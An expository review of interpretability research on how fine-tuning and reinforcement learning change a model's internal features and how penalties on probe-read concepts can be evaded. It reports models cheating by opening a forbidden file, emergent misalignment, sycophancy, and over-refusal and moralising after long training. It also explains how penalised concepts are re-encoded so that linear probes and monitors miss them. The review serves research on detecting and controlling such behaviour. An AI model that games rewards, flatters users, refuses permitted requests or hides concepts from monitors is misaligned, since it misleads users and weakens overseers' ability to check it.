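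In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking, such as remembering which box holds the apple. Models fine-tuned on mathematics are much better at this. The researchers found that largely the same circuit, or set of components, performs the task before and after fine-tuning, and that its features keep their role. The fine-tuned models did better mainly because they made better use of information about the correct entity's position.

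In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied toxicity in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They found vectors in its weights that promote toxic words, then used DPO to make its output less toxic. Training hardly changed the vectors, but it shifted the activations slightly so that they triggered the vectors less often. The researchers could bring the toxicity back by making a few of the vectors easier to trigger.

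Recent work confirms much of this, but not the idea that fine-tuning adds only a thin wrapper. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared how well six base models and their fine-tuned versions judged whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers often ranked them in the wrong order and, on average, became less accurate after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had the opposite effect when models judged whether sentences containing a negation were true. Probes could read the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers did not reflect it until fine-tuning corrected them.

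Laubrock then joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of another. In the two models with published intermediate versions, the change in how the models judged authorship came from weights in the early layers. From the middle of the network onwards, copying activations at the positions after the text transferred the new behaviour from one version to the other, but copying activations at the positions of the text itself did not. Largely the same inputs still activated the representation of the text, but its effect on the answer had changed.

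A small amount of data could determine that effect. After Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data, the model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became systematically wrong on chat messages, consistent with the results of a probe trained only on news. The training had apparently tied the answer to a feature associated with AI authorship in news but human authorship in chats.

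Fine-tuning does not always reuse existing features unchanged. Tsatsos cites a 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues in which some training methods produced a distinct mechanism for refusal. In reasoning models, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* found that fine-tuning on worked examples repurposed features shared with the base model and suppressed some that only the base model had. Fine-tuning still mostly works with existing features, but a feature that survives can come to respond to new inputs or have a new effect.

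### Drift under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning seems to move features less than training on examples does. Tsatsos found that the activations of models trained only by reinforcement learning were almost identical to the base models', with cosines of at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for distilled models. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used crosscoders and found many features unique to models trained on examples but few unique to models trained by reinforcement learning. It identified these features by the relative lengths of their vectors, which shrinkage can distort, so the difference between the two methods is more reliable than the exact counts.

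In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small Qwen model for solving mathematics problems and saved 13 versions during training. To track how features changed, they trained a single sparse autoencoder on activations from all 13. Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest change was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the output. Features for arithmetic operators, step breaks and the symbols around formulas became stronger, while features for the objects and units in the problems became weaker.

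Much of the early gain was in formatting. A strict grader required both the right answer and the right format, while a lenient one required only the right answer. Adding the strengthened features to the original model raised its strict score from 5.0 to 19.2 percent, close to the trained model's 17.5 percent, but changed its lenient score little. After 2,000 more steps of training, the lenient score rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, so longer training also improved the mathematics.

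In this experiment, fine-tuning changed the strength of the features, and steering showed that the increase was enough to change the format of the answers. The method is less informative about whether a concept moved to a new direction, because it holds every direction in the dictionary fixed. If a concept rotated, the method would show only that some features weakened while others strengthened.

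These were also small models with a narrow reward. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that leading models increasingly write their reasoning in odd and sometimes unreadable language, and that what their words refer to can change. The reward depends only on the final answer, so nothing keeps the reasoning close to ordinary English. A change in what words mean doesn't show that the features behind them changed, but it is a reason not to assume that long training runs will disturb features as little as short ones do.

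### Emergent misalignment

Small changes inside a model can change its behavior broadly. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. OpenAI researchers looked for the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), where they also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field, such as health or law. A model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

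The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text and kept it fixed. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning, selected the 1,000 of 2.1 million features whose activation had risen most, and steered with each. The feature that stood out was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

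The steering results show that the feature could already cause misaligned answers before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changed what triggers it, so that it became active on everyday questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning strengthened the persona because such a character is likely to give bad advice, which lowers the training loss, and that this strengthened the persona's other habits too. On Dretske's account, the feature would not have acquired a new meaning, because training recruited it for what it causes and not for anything it indicates.

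Reinforcement learning had the same effect. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, it became misaligned in several fields. It sometimes called itself a "bad boy" in its written reasoning. Because a reward is only a number and contains far less information than thousands of written examples, they take the result as a sign that the training drew on a representation the model already had.

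The toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared once the share reached somewhere between 25 and 75 percent, depending on the field. It was easy to reverse with further training, as 35 steps on secure code reduced the misalignment rate to 0.1 percent and 35 steps on good health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent. But the dictionary of features came from the original model, so it could have missed a feature that fine-tuning created. The researchers expect that studying longer training will require tools such as crosscoders.

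Later studies track similar changes during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) measures how a model's activations on 115 neutral prompts shift along seven trait directions, and uses the shift to predict misalignment. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measures a concept's strength by the length of its difference-of-means vector, and compares that length before and after fine-tuning. In all seven cases examined, changes in concept directions correlated with changes in behaviour, while concepts such as stereotyping stayed fairly stable. Both results are correlational, so the steering experiments on GPT-4o are stronger evidence.

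### Sycophancy from neutral-looking data

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior broadly even when the training data isn't plainly bad, as it is in emergent misalignment. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports such a change in OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. The test used 1,000 factual questions that the model answered correctly, followed by objections such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The model switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time before direct preference optimization (DPO) and 32 percent of the time afterwards.

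Almost nothing in the data seemed to explain this. Users corrected a fact in only 11 examples (0.004 percent), and in none of them did the model abandon a right answer to please the user. Preferred answers agreed with users no more often than rejected ones did (5.9 versus 6.4 percent). When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false claim, that answer was preferred only 10.6 percent of the time.

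The cause was which models had written the answers. In half of the main data, Qwen3 32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. When one model writes every preferred answer, the trained model can best lower its DPO loss by becoming more like that model and less like the other, even in ways the examples never show. Blank and colleagues tested this by swapping the labels. The model trained on this half of the data gave in 35 percent of the time with the original labels and 0.6 percent of the time with the labels swapped.

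Across 15 further training runs, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate. Training the model only to imitate the preferred answers produced less than half of the increase, so the contrast with the rejected answers mattered.

Filtering the data did not reduce sycophancy, because the signal was spread thinly across the examples. The researchers scored each example by how closely the difference between its two answers matched the change in the model's activations, then removed the 60,000 highest-scoring ones. A random 75,000 examples were enough to produce the full effect. The effect isn't limited to this dataset. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirmed in five models that DPO on preference pairs with no visible connection to a trait can strengthen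 the trait, although its researchers had selected the pairs to do so.

Blank and colleagues measured how the model behaved when users objected, so their results clearly show a change only in behaviour. The model's sycophancy feature may have become more active under pressure, or later layers may have come to respond more strongly to the same activation. Telling these apart would require scoring the feature on identical conversations before and after DPO, then steering both versions of the model by the same amount. Fel and colleagues later limited the increase in sycophancy without changing the data, by penalising the model's reliance on sycophancy when it compared answers.

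## How training pressure moves a concept

Ordinary fine-tuning can change a concept's direction even though nothing in the loss refers to that concept. A feature penalty does refer to it, so the movement is easier to predict. Fel and colleagues derived the changes to expect in a network small enough to analyse by hand, then looked for them in larger models. They found that a penalised concept can move to a new direction, disappear from the layer, or remain in a form that no linear probe can detect.

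### Penalties on expression and reliance

Fel and colleagues write the training loss as

loss = *R* + *λω*.

Here *R* is the task loss, such as prediction error or the negative of the expected reward. *ω* measures how far the model breaks a rule about a concept, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty for breaking it. The rule can limit how strongly the model expresses the concept or how much the model relies on it.

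An expression penalty averages the concept's total score over the answers the model might write, sometimes giving later tokens less weight.

The trainer penalises reliance on a concept by splitting the network at a chosen layer. The encoder below it turns the input into activations *z*, and the readout above it turns *z* into a number *s(z)*, such as the score for "waterbird". The penalty is the square of the rate at which *s(z)* changes as *z* moves along the concept direction *v*. If the readout is linear with weights *w*, this rate is *w*ᵀ*v*, so the penalty is zero exactly when moving *z* along *v* doesn't change the score. Other versions delete the concept's component, add noise to it, or swap in the component from another example. With a linear readout and fixed activations, all of these penalties are zero under the same condition, but they can have different effects when training also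 changes the activations.

This section uses a small example task with two inputs, a core feature *c* that the model should use and an unwanted feature *u* that it shouldn't. The inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance one, and the target is *y* = *c* + 0.5*u*. A model whose two activations are *c* and *u*, with readout weights (1, 0.5), predicts the target perfectly. An expression penalty on *u* pushes the encoder to shrink the second activation, while a reliance penalty pushes the readout's weight on that activation towards zero.

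Suppose the task loss is half the mean squared error, the penalty is *λ* times the square of the second weight, and the encoder is fixed. The weight then settles at 0.5/(1 + 2*λ*), which is 0.17 for *λ* = 1 and 0.02 for *λ* = 10. A finite penalty therefore reduces reliance without eliminating it. The penalty also makes the predictions worse, so if the encoder can change, training could lower the loss by giving the model another way to use *u*.

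### The two terms of the gradient

Suppose a model gives a particular answer with probability *p*, and a probe gives that answer a harm score *g*. The answer adds *pg* to an expression penalty, and by the product rule,

change in *pg* = *g* × (change in *p*) + *p* × (change in *g*).

Adding this up over all possible answers gives the gradient of the penalty,

∇*ω* = E[*g* ∇log *p*] + E[∇*g*],

where E is an average over the answers the model samples. The sampling term, E[*g* ∇log *p*], makes high-scoring answers less likely. The encoding term, E[∇*g*], lowers the scores of answers whose text stays the same. For example, a harmful answer with probability 0.2 and score 3 adds 0.6 to the penalty. Training can halve this by making the answer half as likely, or by changing the activations so that the same answer scores 1.5. Only making it less likely protects anyone.

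Detaching the score removes the encoding term, so no gradient directly pushes the model to encode the same text differently. When the score is attached, the encoding can change quickly. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a language model's activations shifted across a frozen probe's boundary during the first five training steps. When the researchers kept refitting the probe instead, its direction turned by up to about 90 degrees.

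The representation can still change when the score is detached, because the sampling term updates the weights that compute the activations the probe reads. The same answer can therefore get a different score after an update. This is a side effect, like the drift in ordinary fine-tuning, but if it happens to lower the scores of harmful answers, those answers lose less reward and can become more common again. A frozen reader avoids this side effect.

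### Why a removed concept comes back

Fel and colleagues study where a concept moves when its direction is deleted from the activations throughout training. If the unit vector *a* is the concept direction, the matrix *P* = *I* − *aa*ᵀ removes the component along *a* and leaves the rest unchanged. This is the limit of a very strong penalty. The model can then use the concept again only by encoding it somewhere else.

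Their simplest model has two linear layers. The encoder computes *z* = *Wx* from the input *x*, the projection gives *h* = *Pz*, and the readout gives the prediction *w*ᵀ*h*. Let *e* be the prediction minus the target. For half the mean squared error, gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to

- −*PW* E[*ex*] for the readout *w*, and
- −(*Pw*) E[*ex*]ᵀ for the encoder *W*.

The column of *W* that multiplies the unwanted feature, *W*ᵤ, determines how the encoder represents that feature. It changes in proportion to

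−(*Pw*) E[*eu*].

The vector *Pw* is the direction along which the activations can still affect the readout. The average E[*eu*] measures how strongly the error correlates with *u*, and therefore how much recovering *u* would improve performance on the task.

The old encoding of *u* along *a* receives no gradient, because *Pw* has no component along *a*. It stays as it was while a new encoding grows along *Pw*, the direction the readout already uses for the core features. This growth starts immediately, even if the projection removes *u* perfectly, because neither *Pw* nor E[*eu*] depends on how much of *u* is left.

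The formula also implies that re-encoding should not happen when *u* does not help with the task, because E[*eu*] is then zero and training does not push the encoder to re-encode *u*. Pressure to re-encode harmfulness therefore depends on whether representing it would improve the rest of the objective.

Modern networks are deeper than this, and each block of layers adds its output to a shared stream of activations. Fel and colleagues prove that every block below the projection receives the same signal to rebuild the concept. Only the last of these blocks has output weights whose component along *a* stays fixed. Earlier blocks can change how they write the concept even along *a*. This helps explain why deleting the pirate part of the gradient failed for Goodfire.

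### A worked example

The model above has target *y* = *c* + 0.5*u*, activations (*c*, *u*) and readout weights (1, 0.5). If the second activation is deleted, the prediction becomes *c*, so the error is *e* = *c* − (*c* + 0.5*u*) = −0.5*u*.

Since *u* has variance one and is independent of *c*, E[*eu*] = −0.5 and E[*ec*] = 0. The surviving readout is *Pw* = (1, 0). The encoder's column for *u* therefore changes at the rate

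−(1, 0) × (−0.5) = (0.5, 0).

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step changes the first activation from *c* to *c* + 0.05*u*. The readout weights don't change on this step, because the only activation they receive is still uncorrelated with the error.

If training continues in very small steps until the error is zero, the first activation becomes about 0.946*c* + 0.473*u*, and its readout weight rises to 1.057. Their product is *c* + 0.5*u*, so the model again predicts the target perfectly, but a fifth of the first activation's variance now comes from *u*.

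This changes the first direction's meaning in several of the senses distinguished earlier. The direction used to respond only to *c*, and now it also responds to *u*. Steering along it no longer corresponds to a change in the core feature alone. If *c* were the accuracy of an answer and *u* its flattery of the user, rewarding accuracy through this direction would now partly reward flattery, even though the original penalty was aimed at a different direction.

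Meanwhile, the second activation still equals *u* exactly before the projection. A probe placed there would work perfectly and show no change, because the feature has the same triggers as before, even though it no longer affects the prediction. Fel and colleagues therefore monitor the activations after the projection, which are the ones the rest of the model uses.

With only one surviving activation, *c* and *u* have to share a direction. A larger network can separate them. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small nonlinear network with six core features and a stream of 32 activations. They removed the unwanted feature once and kept training. As training continued, they fitted new removals to see how much else these would delete. A model without access to the unwanted feature could have reached 60.8 percent accuracy. During the first 1,000 steps, a new removal cut accuracy to between 42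 and 56 percent, so it was also deleting part of the core features. Over the last 2,000 of 6,000 steps, accuracy after a new removal was 57 to 60 percent. In all five training runs, the mixing was strongest soon after the intervention and had largely disappeared by the end.

Training length also matters when the core features partly predict the unwanted one. The model can then recover some of its lost accuracy by relying more on the core features. In the linear model, this recovery is quick, while the last part of the return to relying on *u* is slow. Fel and colleagues derive a formula for the best time to stop. If the core features explain about 90 percent of the variance in *u*, stopping at that time leaves reliance on *u* at 53 percent of its old level, with only about 2 percent of the added loss unrecovered. If *u* is independent of the core features, stopping early has no such advantage.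 The calculation holds the readout fixed, but it gives a reason to expect short fine-tuning runs to preserve an intervention better than long ones.

### A code that linear probes miss

An obvious response to re-encoding is to find the concept's new direction and remove that as well. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure) removes everything a linear classifier could use to detect a concept. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every class. A linear classifier's average score on a class equals its score on that class's average activation, so if the average activations are the same, the average scores are too. For the usual convex losses, this means the classifier can't beat a constant guess.

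LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the activations. It estimates how much of the concept each activation vector contains and subtracts that amount along the concept's difference of means. In the earlier example, a model has activations *h* + *n* and *n*, where *h* is harmfulness and *n* is noise. The difference between the two activations is exactly *h*, so LEACE can subtract *h* from the first and leave (*n*, *n*). Deleting the first axis would also remove harmfulness, but it would leave (0, *n*), losing the unrelated noise in the first activation.

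Equal averages don't remove all information, as the earlier discussion of nonlinear probes showed, and a network can exploit this by storing a product. Suppose *c* and *u* are each +1 or −1, independently, and an activation equals *cu*. The activation averages zero for either value of *u*, so a linear probe can't recover *u* from it. But a nonlinear layer that also receives *c* can recover *u* by multiplying the two, because *c* × *cu* = *u*.

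Networks get codes like this almost for free from ReLU units, standard components that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's input is 2*c* + *u*, its output is 3 or 1 when *c* is +1, depending on *u*, and 0 when *c* is −1. For these four cases the output is exactly

1 + *c* + 0.5*u* + 0.5*cu*.

In a layer with many such units, a linear eraser can cancel the *u* terms and leave some of the *cu* terms. Fel and colleagues found such a code in their small network before any intervention, and even before training. With continued training, the code grew stronger and the next layer learned to read it.

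Learning a product code is slower than linear re-encoding. At first no later layer reads the product code well, so strengthening the code hardly reduces the loss. The code is also weak and poorly organised, so learning to read it hardly helps either. Later layers can read a new linear encoding from the start, because it grows along a direction they already use.

Frequent refitting can reverse this advantage. Fel and colleagues recomputed the removed direction at different intervals over 6,000 steps and measured *R*², the share of the variance in *u* that a probe could explain. They also fitted a new removal and checked whether accuracy fell. The best possible accuracy was 80.6 percent with *u* and 65.2 percent without it.

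| | Refit every 20 steps or more | Refit every 10 steps or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| *R*² of a linear probe | 0.90 to 0.93 | At most 0.014 |
| Accuracy after a new removal | About 50 percent | About 80 percent |
| Main form of the concept | Linear | Nonlinear |

With slow refitting, the network had time between removals to rebuild a linear encoding of *u*, which a linear probe could detect. The next removal deleted that encoding along with part of the core features. With fast refitting, the linear encoding had no time to grow, but the product code accumulated because the projection didn't remove it. The network then used *u* about as well as before. A linear probe found almost no trace of *u*, but a small neural network probe still recovered it with an *R*² of 0.99.

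These results came from a single training run at each interval, and the boundary between 10 and 20 steps does not hold in general. In another version of the experiment, with five runs and a slightly different task, refitting every 20 steps also produced a nonlinear code, after 600 to 800 steps. Just before each refit, a linear probe had an *R*² of 0.12 to 0.27, compared with 0.95 to 0.96 for a nonlinear probe. Both versions support the same mechanism but give different safe refitting intervals.

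The nonlinear code is useful only if a later layer can decode it. When Fel and colleagues removed the nonlinear block above the projection, repeated refitting reduced accuracy to chance. Each refit removed some of the core features, and the linear readout could not use the product code instead. An intervention near the end of a network is therefore harder to circumvent in this way than one followed by many nonlinear layers.

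### Birds and backgrounds

Fel and colleagues tested these ideas on real images in the Waterbirds experiment, where bird and background always match during training. They fine-tuned Meta's image model DINOv2. They then estimated a background direction from 64 other birds and tested the classifier on 256 new ones, showing each bird on both backgrounds.

Penalising reliance on the background at the last layer raised worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model did worst) from 51.6 percent to between 93 and 97.7 percent, depending on the form of the penalty. These figures are averages over three runs in which every layer was free to change. The penalty therefore supplied information that the labels lacked, which came from the 128 paired images. Without examples that separate the wanted feature from the unwanted one, the right direction would be harder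 to find.

#### Refreshing the direction

During ordinary training, the background direction hardly moved. When the researchers penalised the original direction throughout training, worst-group accuracy rose, but the background was re-encoded in a different direction that the penalty did not cover, as the two-layer model predicts. Recomputing the direction every 100 steps let the penalty track the background as its direction changed.

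How often to recompute depends on how fast the concept moves, which depends on the learning rate and on how much the concept would help with the task. In a separate test with ten runs, recomputing every 50 steps kept up with the background. Worst-group accuracy rose from about 85 to 95 percent after the first recomputation and stayed there. Recomputing every 5,000 steps let the classifier's reliance on the background grow back in between. Recomputing also restarts the pressure to re-encode each time, because it removes information the classifier had begun to use again.

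#### Erasing the background

A refreshed penalty left the background readable in some runs and removed much of it in others. One version penalized only the readout's sensitivity, which is (*w*ᵀ*v*)² for a linear readout. The readout can bring this penalty to zero by ignoring the background, and the original background probe stayed almost perfect. Another version multiplied the sensitivity by the activation's component along *v*, giving (*w*ᵀ*v*)²(*z*ᵀ*v*)². This penalty is also zero if the encoder stops representing the background along *v*, and the original probe fell to near chance.

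The old probe could have failed just because the model had re-encoded the information, so the researchers also fitted new probes. In DINOv2, new linear and nonlinear probes both fell from an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.84, and the nonlinear probe never beat the linear one by more than 0.02. Much of the information about the background had therefore disappeared rather than moved into a product code. With the same penalty, a new linear probe could still easily read the background in ResNet-50, an older type of image network, so the form of the penalty alone doesn't determine the outcome.

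Trainers can discourage erasure by blocking the gradient through the factor *z*ᵀ*v*, so that the penalty can change the readout but not the activation it multiplies. Fel and colleagues varied how much of this gradient they let through. The background stayed readable when they let little through, but the original probe failed abruptly past a threshold. A stronger penalty lowered that threshold. A small change in the loss can determine whether a model stops using a concept or stops representing it. Erasure would be the wrong outcome for harmfulness, because a model must recognise harmful requests to refuse them.

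#### Applying LEACE

After the researchers applied LEACE at the ninth block of DINOv2, a nonlinear probe could still read the background of an image, but linear probes mostly could not. The original background probe scored an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe scored 0.59, both close to guessing, while the nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Images with water and images with land had the same average activation, but the covariance of their activations differed. Within two more layers, linear probes could read the background again.

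This result qualifies *LEACE*'s suggestion that erasing concepts from deep networks may not require nonlinear methods, since networks seem to encode features in linear subspaces. The paper's theorem still holds here, but it covers only linear classifiers applied to a given set of activations. It doesn't guarantee that later nonlinear layers can't recover the concept, particularly when training can adapt them to the eraser.

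At the last layer, where LEACE was refitted at every step, its effect on the background resembled that in the worked example. The researchers compared the background's difference of means with the corresponding direction for the type of bird, using the activations just before erasure. The cosine between them rose from 0.04 to 0.39 in DINOv2 and from 0.14 to 0.44 in ResNet-50. As the two directions overlapped more, each new erasure risked removing part of what the classifier was supposed to use. This is weaker evidence of entanglement than the toy model, because bird and background always matched in the training data and the labels may have drawn the two directions together. Overlap is also not inevitable. Fel and colleagues found little of it when they penalised sycophancy in a language model.

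The theory assumes one unwanted feature, usually independent of the others, and an intervention that removes it at one place. A large language model has many related concepts and can pass information between token positions as well as layers. Fel and colleagues accept that such a model might encode a concept in several features at once or spread it across layers, and that their five levels of monitoring might not catch this. The two-layer derivation is best read as showing that re-encoding can happen without deception or planning, as long as the task rewards the concept and the intervention leaves a route open. It can't be used to predict how fast this happens in a frontier model.

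### Stricter erasure and permitted routes

Equalising the averages leaves information in how activations vary together, so one could try to equalise that too. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, tested this on networks' training images rather than their activations. LEACE consistently slowed learning and raised the final loss. They then used a stricter method, QLEACE, which also gives every class the same covariance, meaning that pairs of pixel values vary together in the same way.

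QLEACE slowed simple feedforward networks even more. Two modern architectures also learned slowly at first, but after about 16 passes through the data, their loss dropped sharply and ended below that of networks trained on unedited images. The researchers call this backfiring. QLEACE applies a different transformation to each class, which can leave a new clue to the class in more complicated statistics, and these networks had learned to use that clue.

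The eraser may have supplied the clue in this case, so backfiring doesn't show that a network would move a penalised concept into still more complicated codes by itself. Another version of the eraser applied the same transformation to every image and so could not add such clues, but it left some of the pairwise information in place. Quirke and Belrose conclude that the known methods of quadratic erasure are unreliable. Removing more statistics is therefore not a simple fix for the product code.

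The same pressure for efficiency in training can also concentrate a concept in one place. *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (2026) reports that when a feature is reliably available at a fixed location, gradient descent gradually removes redundant encodings elsewhere. The supplied flags have no effect at first, but the model learns to use them, so changing them steers the text it generates. In the two-layer model, an available copy of *u* removes the correlation between the error and *u*, and with it the pressure to build another copy. This explains why training adds no new encodings, but not why it removes old ones, which the paper attributes to pressure for efficiency.

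This supports Goodfire's advice to give training an acceptable way to lower the loss. A detached feature reward provides one in a limited sense, because the model can earn more reward by changing its answers. If the task still benefits from the concept, the derivation predicts that an attached penalty will damage the original probe more than a detached reward will, even when both reduce the unwanted behaviour.

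## Experiments that penalise a feature in language models

If the prediction about attached penalties holds for language models, two models could behave equally well after training, but the old probe would still work on only one of them. Fel and colleagues found such a case in a number game with an easy way to cheat.

### A forbidden file

In Countdown, the player uses arithmetic to combine a set of numbers into a target number. Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, to play it. The numbers were in one file and the target was in another, which the prompt told the model not to open. The prompt gave only a range that included the target. A correct expression earned a reward of 1 on the first attempt, 0.9 on the second and less after that, so knowing the target helped the model get a higher reward. The model could also learn to find the target without opening that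 file, because the target was always the lowest number in the range.

Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to cheat. Within ten updates, the share of games in which it opened the forbidden file rose from about 15 to 100 percent, and it no longer won any honestly. The researchers then read a score for cheating from the activations and subtracted it from the reward. They tested a detached score, an attached score and a score from a frozen reader, which was a larger Qwen model. All three nearly eliminated cheating within about ten updates, and by the end the model won 96 to 98 percent of games honestly. Penalising a random direction had no such effect, so the result depended on penalising the concept of cheating.

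To see whether the encoding had changed, the researchers ran transcripts written by the original model through each trained model. Every model read the same text, so any loss of accuracy came from changes in the activations. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracy on forbidden and permitted file access. With the attached score, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 in 150 updates, close to guessing. In the other versions it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A new linear probe scored 0.97 or 0.98 on every trained model.

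The smaller drop is probably ordinary drift, because it also occurred with the frozen reader, where nothing in the reward depended on how the trained model encoded the text. The larger drop may look worse than it is, because balanced accuracy depends on a threshold and can fall when training lowers all of a probe's scores, even if forbidden access still scores higher than permitted access. But the concept's direction also changed more with the attached score. The refitted probe's direction was about 58 degrees from the original, compared with 41 to 50 degrees in the other versions.

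The researchers also gave the models chess puzzles, a task they had never trained on, with a forbidden file that held the best move. The original model opened the file 30 percent of the time, the model trained without a penalty 99 percent, and the penalised models at most 0.4 percent. The penalised models also solved 48 to 71 percent of the puzzles honestly, compared with 26 percent for the original, and the frozen reader gave the best result. The training therefore affected more than how the models treated one file name. It may have made them more likely to respect prohibitions, or only more likely to avoid files that contain answers. Testing them on puzzles where they are allowed to open the answer file would distinguish these explanations.

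### Harmfulness as the whole reward

The Countdown experiment rewarded the model for winning, so the penalty only had to rule out one way to win. In another experiment by Fel and colleagues, the reward consisted only of a harmfulness score and a term that kept the model close to its starting point. They trained Mistral 7B and an abliterated Llama 3 8B, both of which answer many harmful requests, for 50 updates. An automated grader called StrongREJECT then scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1.

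With a difference-of-means direction on a frozen reader, harmfulness fell from about 0.7 to 0.01 in both models. For comparison, the researchers repeated the method of *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, which passes gradients through a probe and refits the probe after every update. With that method, harmfulness fell to 0.16 on Mistral and 0.19 on Llama. In each case they chose the least harmful saved version that kept 95 percent of the model's general ability and answered at least 80 percent of a set of safe prompts.

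Training with the attached score lowered the original probe's AUROC on 1,000 held-out answers from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not the probe used in training stayed frozen. A new linear probe scored 0.84 to 0.86. With the frozen reader, the original probe stayed at about 0.84.

These methods differ in several ways, so the researchers also isolated the effect of the gradient. They started with a loss computed on the frozen reader, which could affect the trained model only through its word probabilities, and then added an attached penalty from the original probe. On Mistral, this lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67, and on Llama it fell from 0.84 to 0.74. This drop is the most direct evidence in these experiments that attached gradients break the probe, although each setting had only one run.

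Rotation of the harmfulness direction does not explain the difference. On Mistral, the direction rotated by up to 62 degrees with the attached score, but it also rotated by about 50 degrees with the frozen reader, and in that case the original probe stayed nearly as accurate as before.

Moving the monitor to another layer would not have helped much. The attached penalty acted at layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, because the gradient also changes the layers below the probe. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe at layer 19 had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes still scored 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers. Nonlinear probes scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher, about the same gain as in a model trained without a harm penalty, so there was little sign of the product code found in small networks.

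A low training loss was also misleading. The attached penalty made the activations grow, and the training procedure ignored tokens whose activations were more than twice the usual length. Once enough tokens passed that limit, the loss could be low because the penalty no longer applied to them.

### What the frozen reader cost

The frozen reader kept the original probe working, but the trained models refused more safe requests. On the safe prompts used to choose a version, Mistral answered 80 percent and Llama 86 percent, down from 98 percent for both. On safe prompts not used for that choice, Mistral fell from 91 to 67 percent and Llama from 89 to 81 percent. Fel and colleagues describe this as a few more refusals, which is fair for Llama but understates the change in Mistral.

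Longer training made the problem worse. After 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama, the original probe still had an AUROC of about 0.85 and harmfulness was still 0.01, but Mistral now answered only 40 percent of safe prompts and Llama only 58 percent. Their answers to harmful requests had grown to the maximum length and consisted of moralising or repeated refusals. When asked for a defamatory article about a president, Mistral wrote, "I am not a lawyer and I strongly condemn any illegal activities", and carried on in the same way.

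The reader was frozen, so its harmfulness direction can't have changed here. Instead, under long training, the trained model learned to produce condemnation and disclaimers, which scored even lower than a normal helpful answer. Among the answers used to find the direction, low scores had gone with harmless text. A frozen reader always gives the same text the same score, but a low score may not mean "harmless" on text unlike those original answers. The researchers conclude that training still needs some other limit, such as a penalty on length or on distance from the starting model.

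Training on finished answers avoided some of these problems. When the researchers used StrongREJECT to choose preferred and rejected answers for DPO, the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.86 or 0.87 and the models answered at least 92 percent of the safe prompts used for selection. But harmfulness fell much less, to 0.25 on Mistral.

### Penalising reliance on sycophancy

A reliance penalty should let a model recognise sycophancy without preferring an answer because it is sycophantic. In DPO, the preference margin measures how strongly the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one. Fel and colleagues penalised the margin's dependence on a sycophancy direction at layer 17 of OLMo 3 7B. They used the same kind of preference data that had made the model more sycophantic in Blank and colleagues' experiments.

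The penalised model kept the improvements DPO normally brings on six benchmarks, while its sycophancy stayed near the level before DPO. The method also worked on OLMo models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Filtering the data or adjusting the reward for individual examples worked no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy but loses some of the improvements. Only one of the reliance penalties tested worked well. It multiplies the margin's sensitivity to the direction by the activation's component along it.

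That form of penalty did not erase the concept of sycophancy here, though it had tended to erase the penalised concept in image classifiers. The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, and a refitted linear probe separated the test replies perfectly throughout training. The direction also stayed nearly perpendicular to the one that separated preferred from rejected answers, so there was little sign that the model had come to conflate sycophancy with answer quality.

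The perfect score is limited evidence that the model still represents giving in to pressure, because a new probe could also achieve it by recognising apologetic wording. The test replies came from five templates for giving in, such as "I stand corrected", and five for holding firm, such as "I stand by my answer". A better test would use replies with the same wording in different situations, such as an apology that gives in to pressure and an apology that accepts a valid correction.

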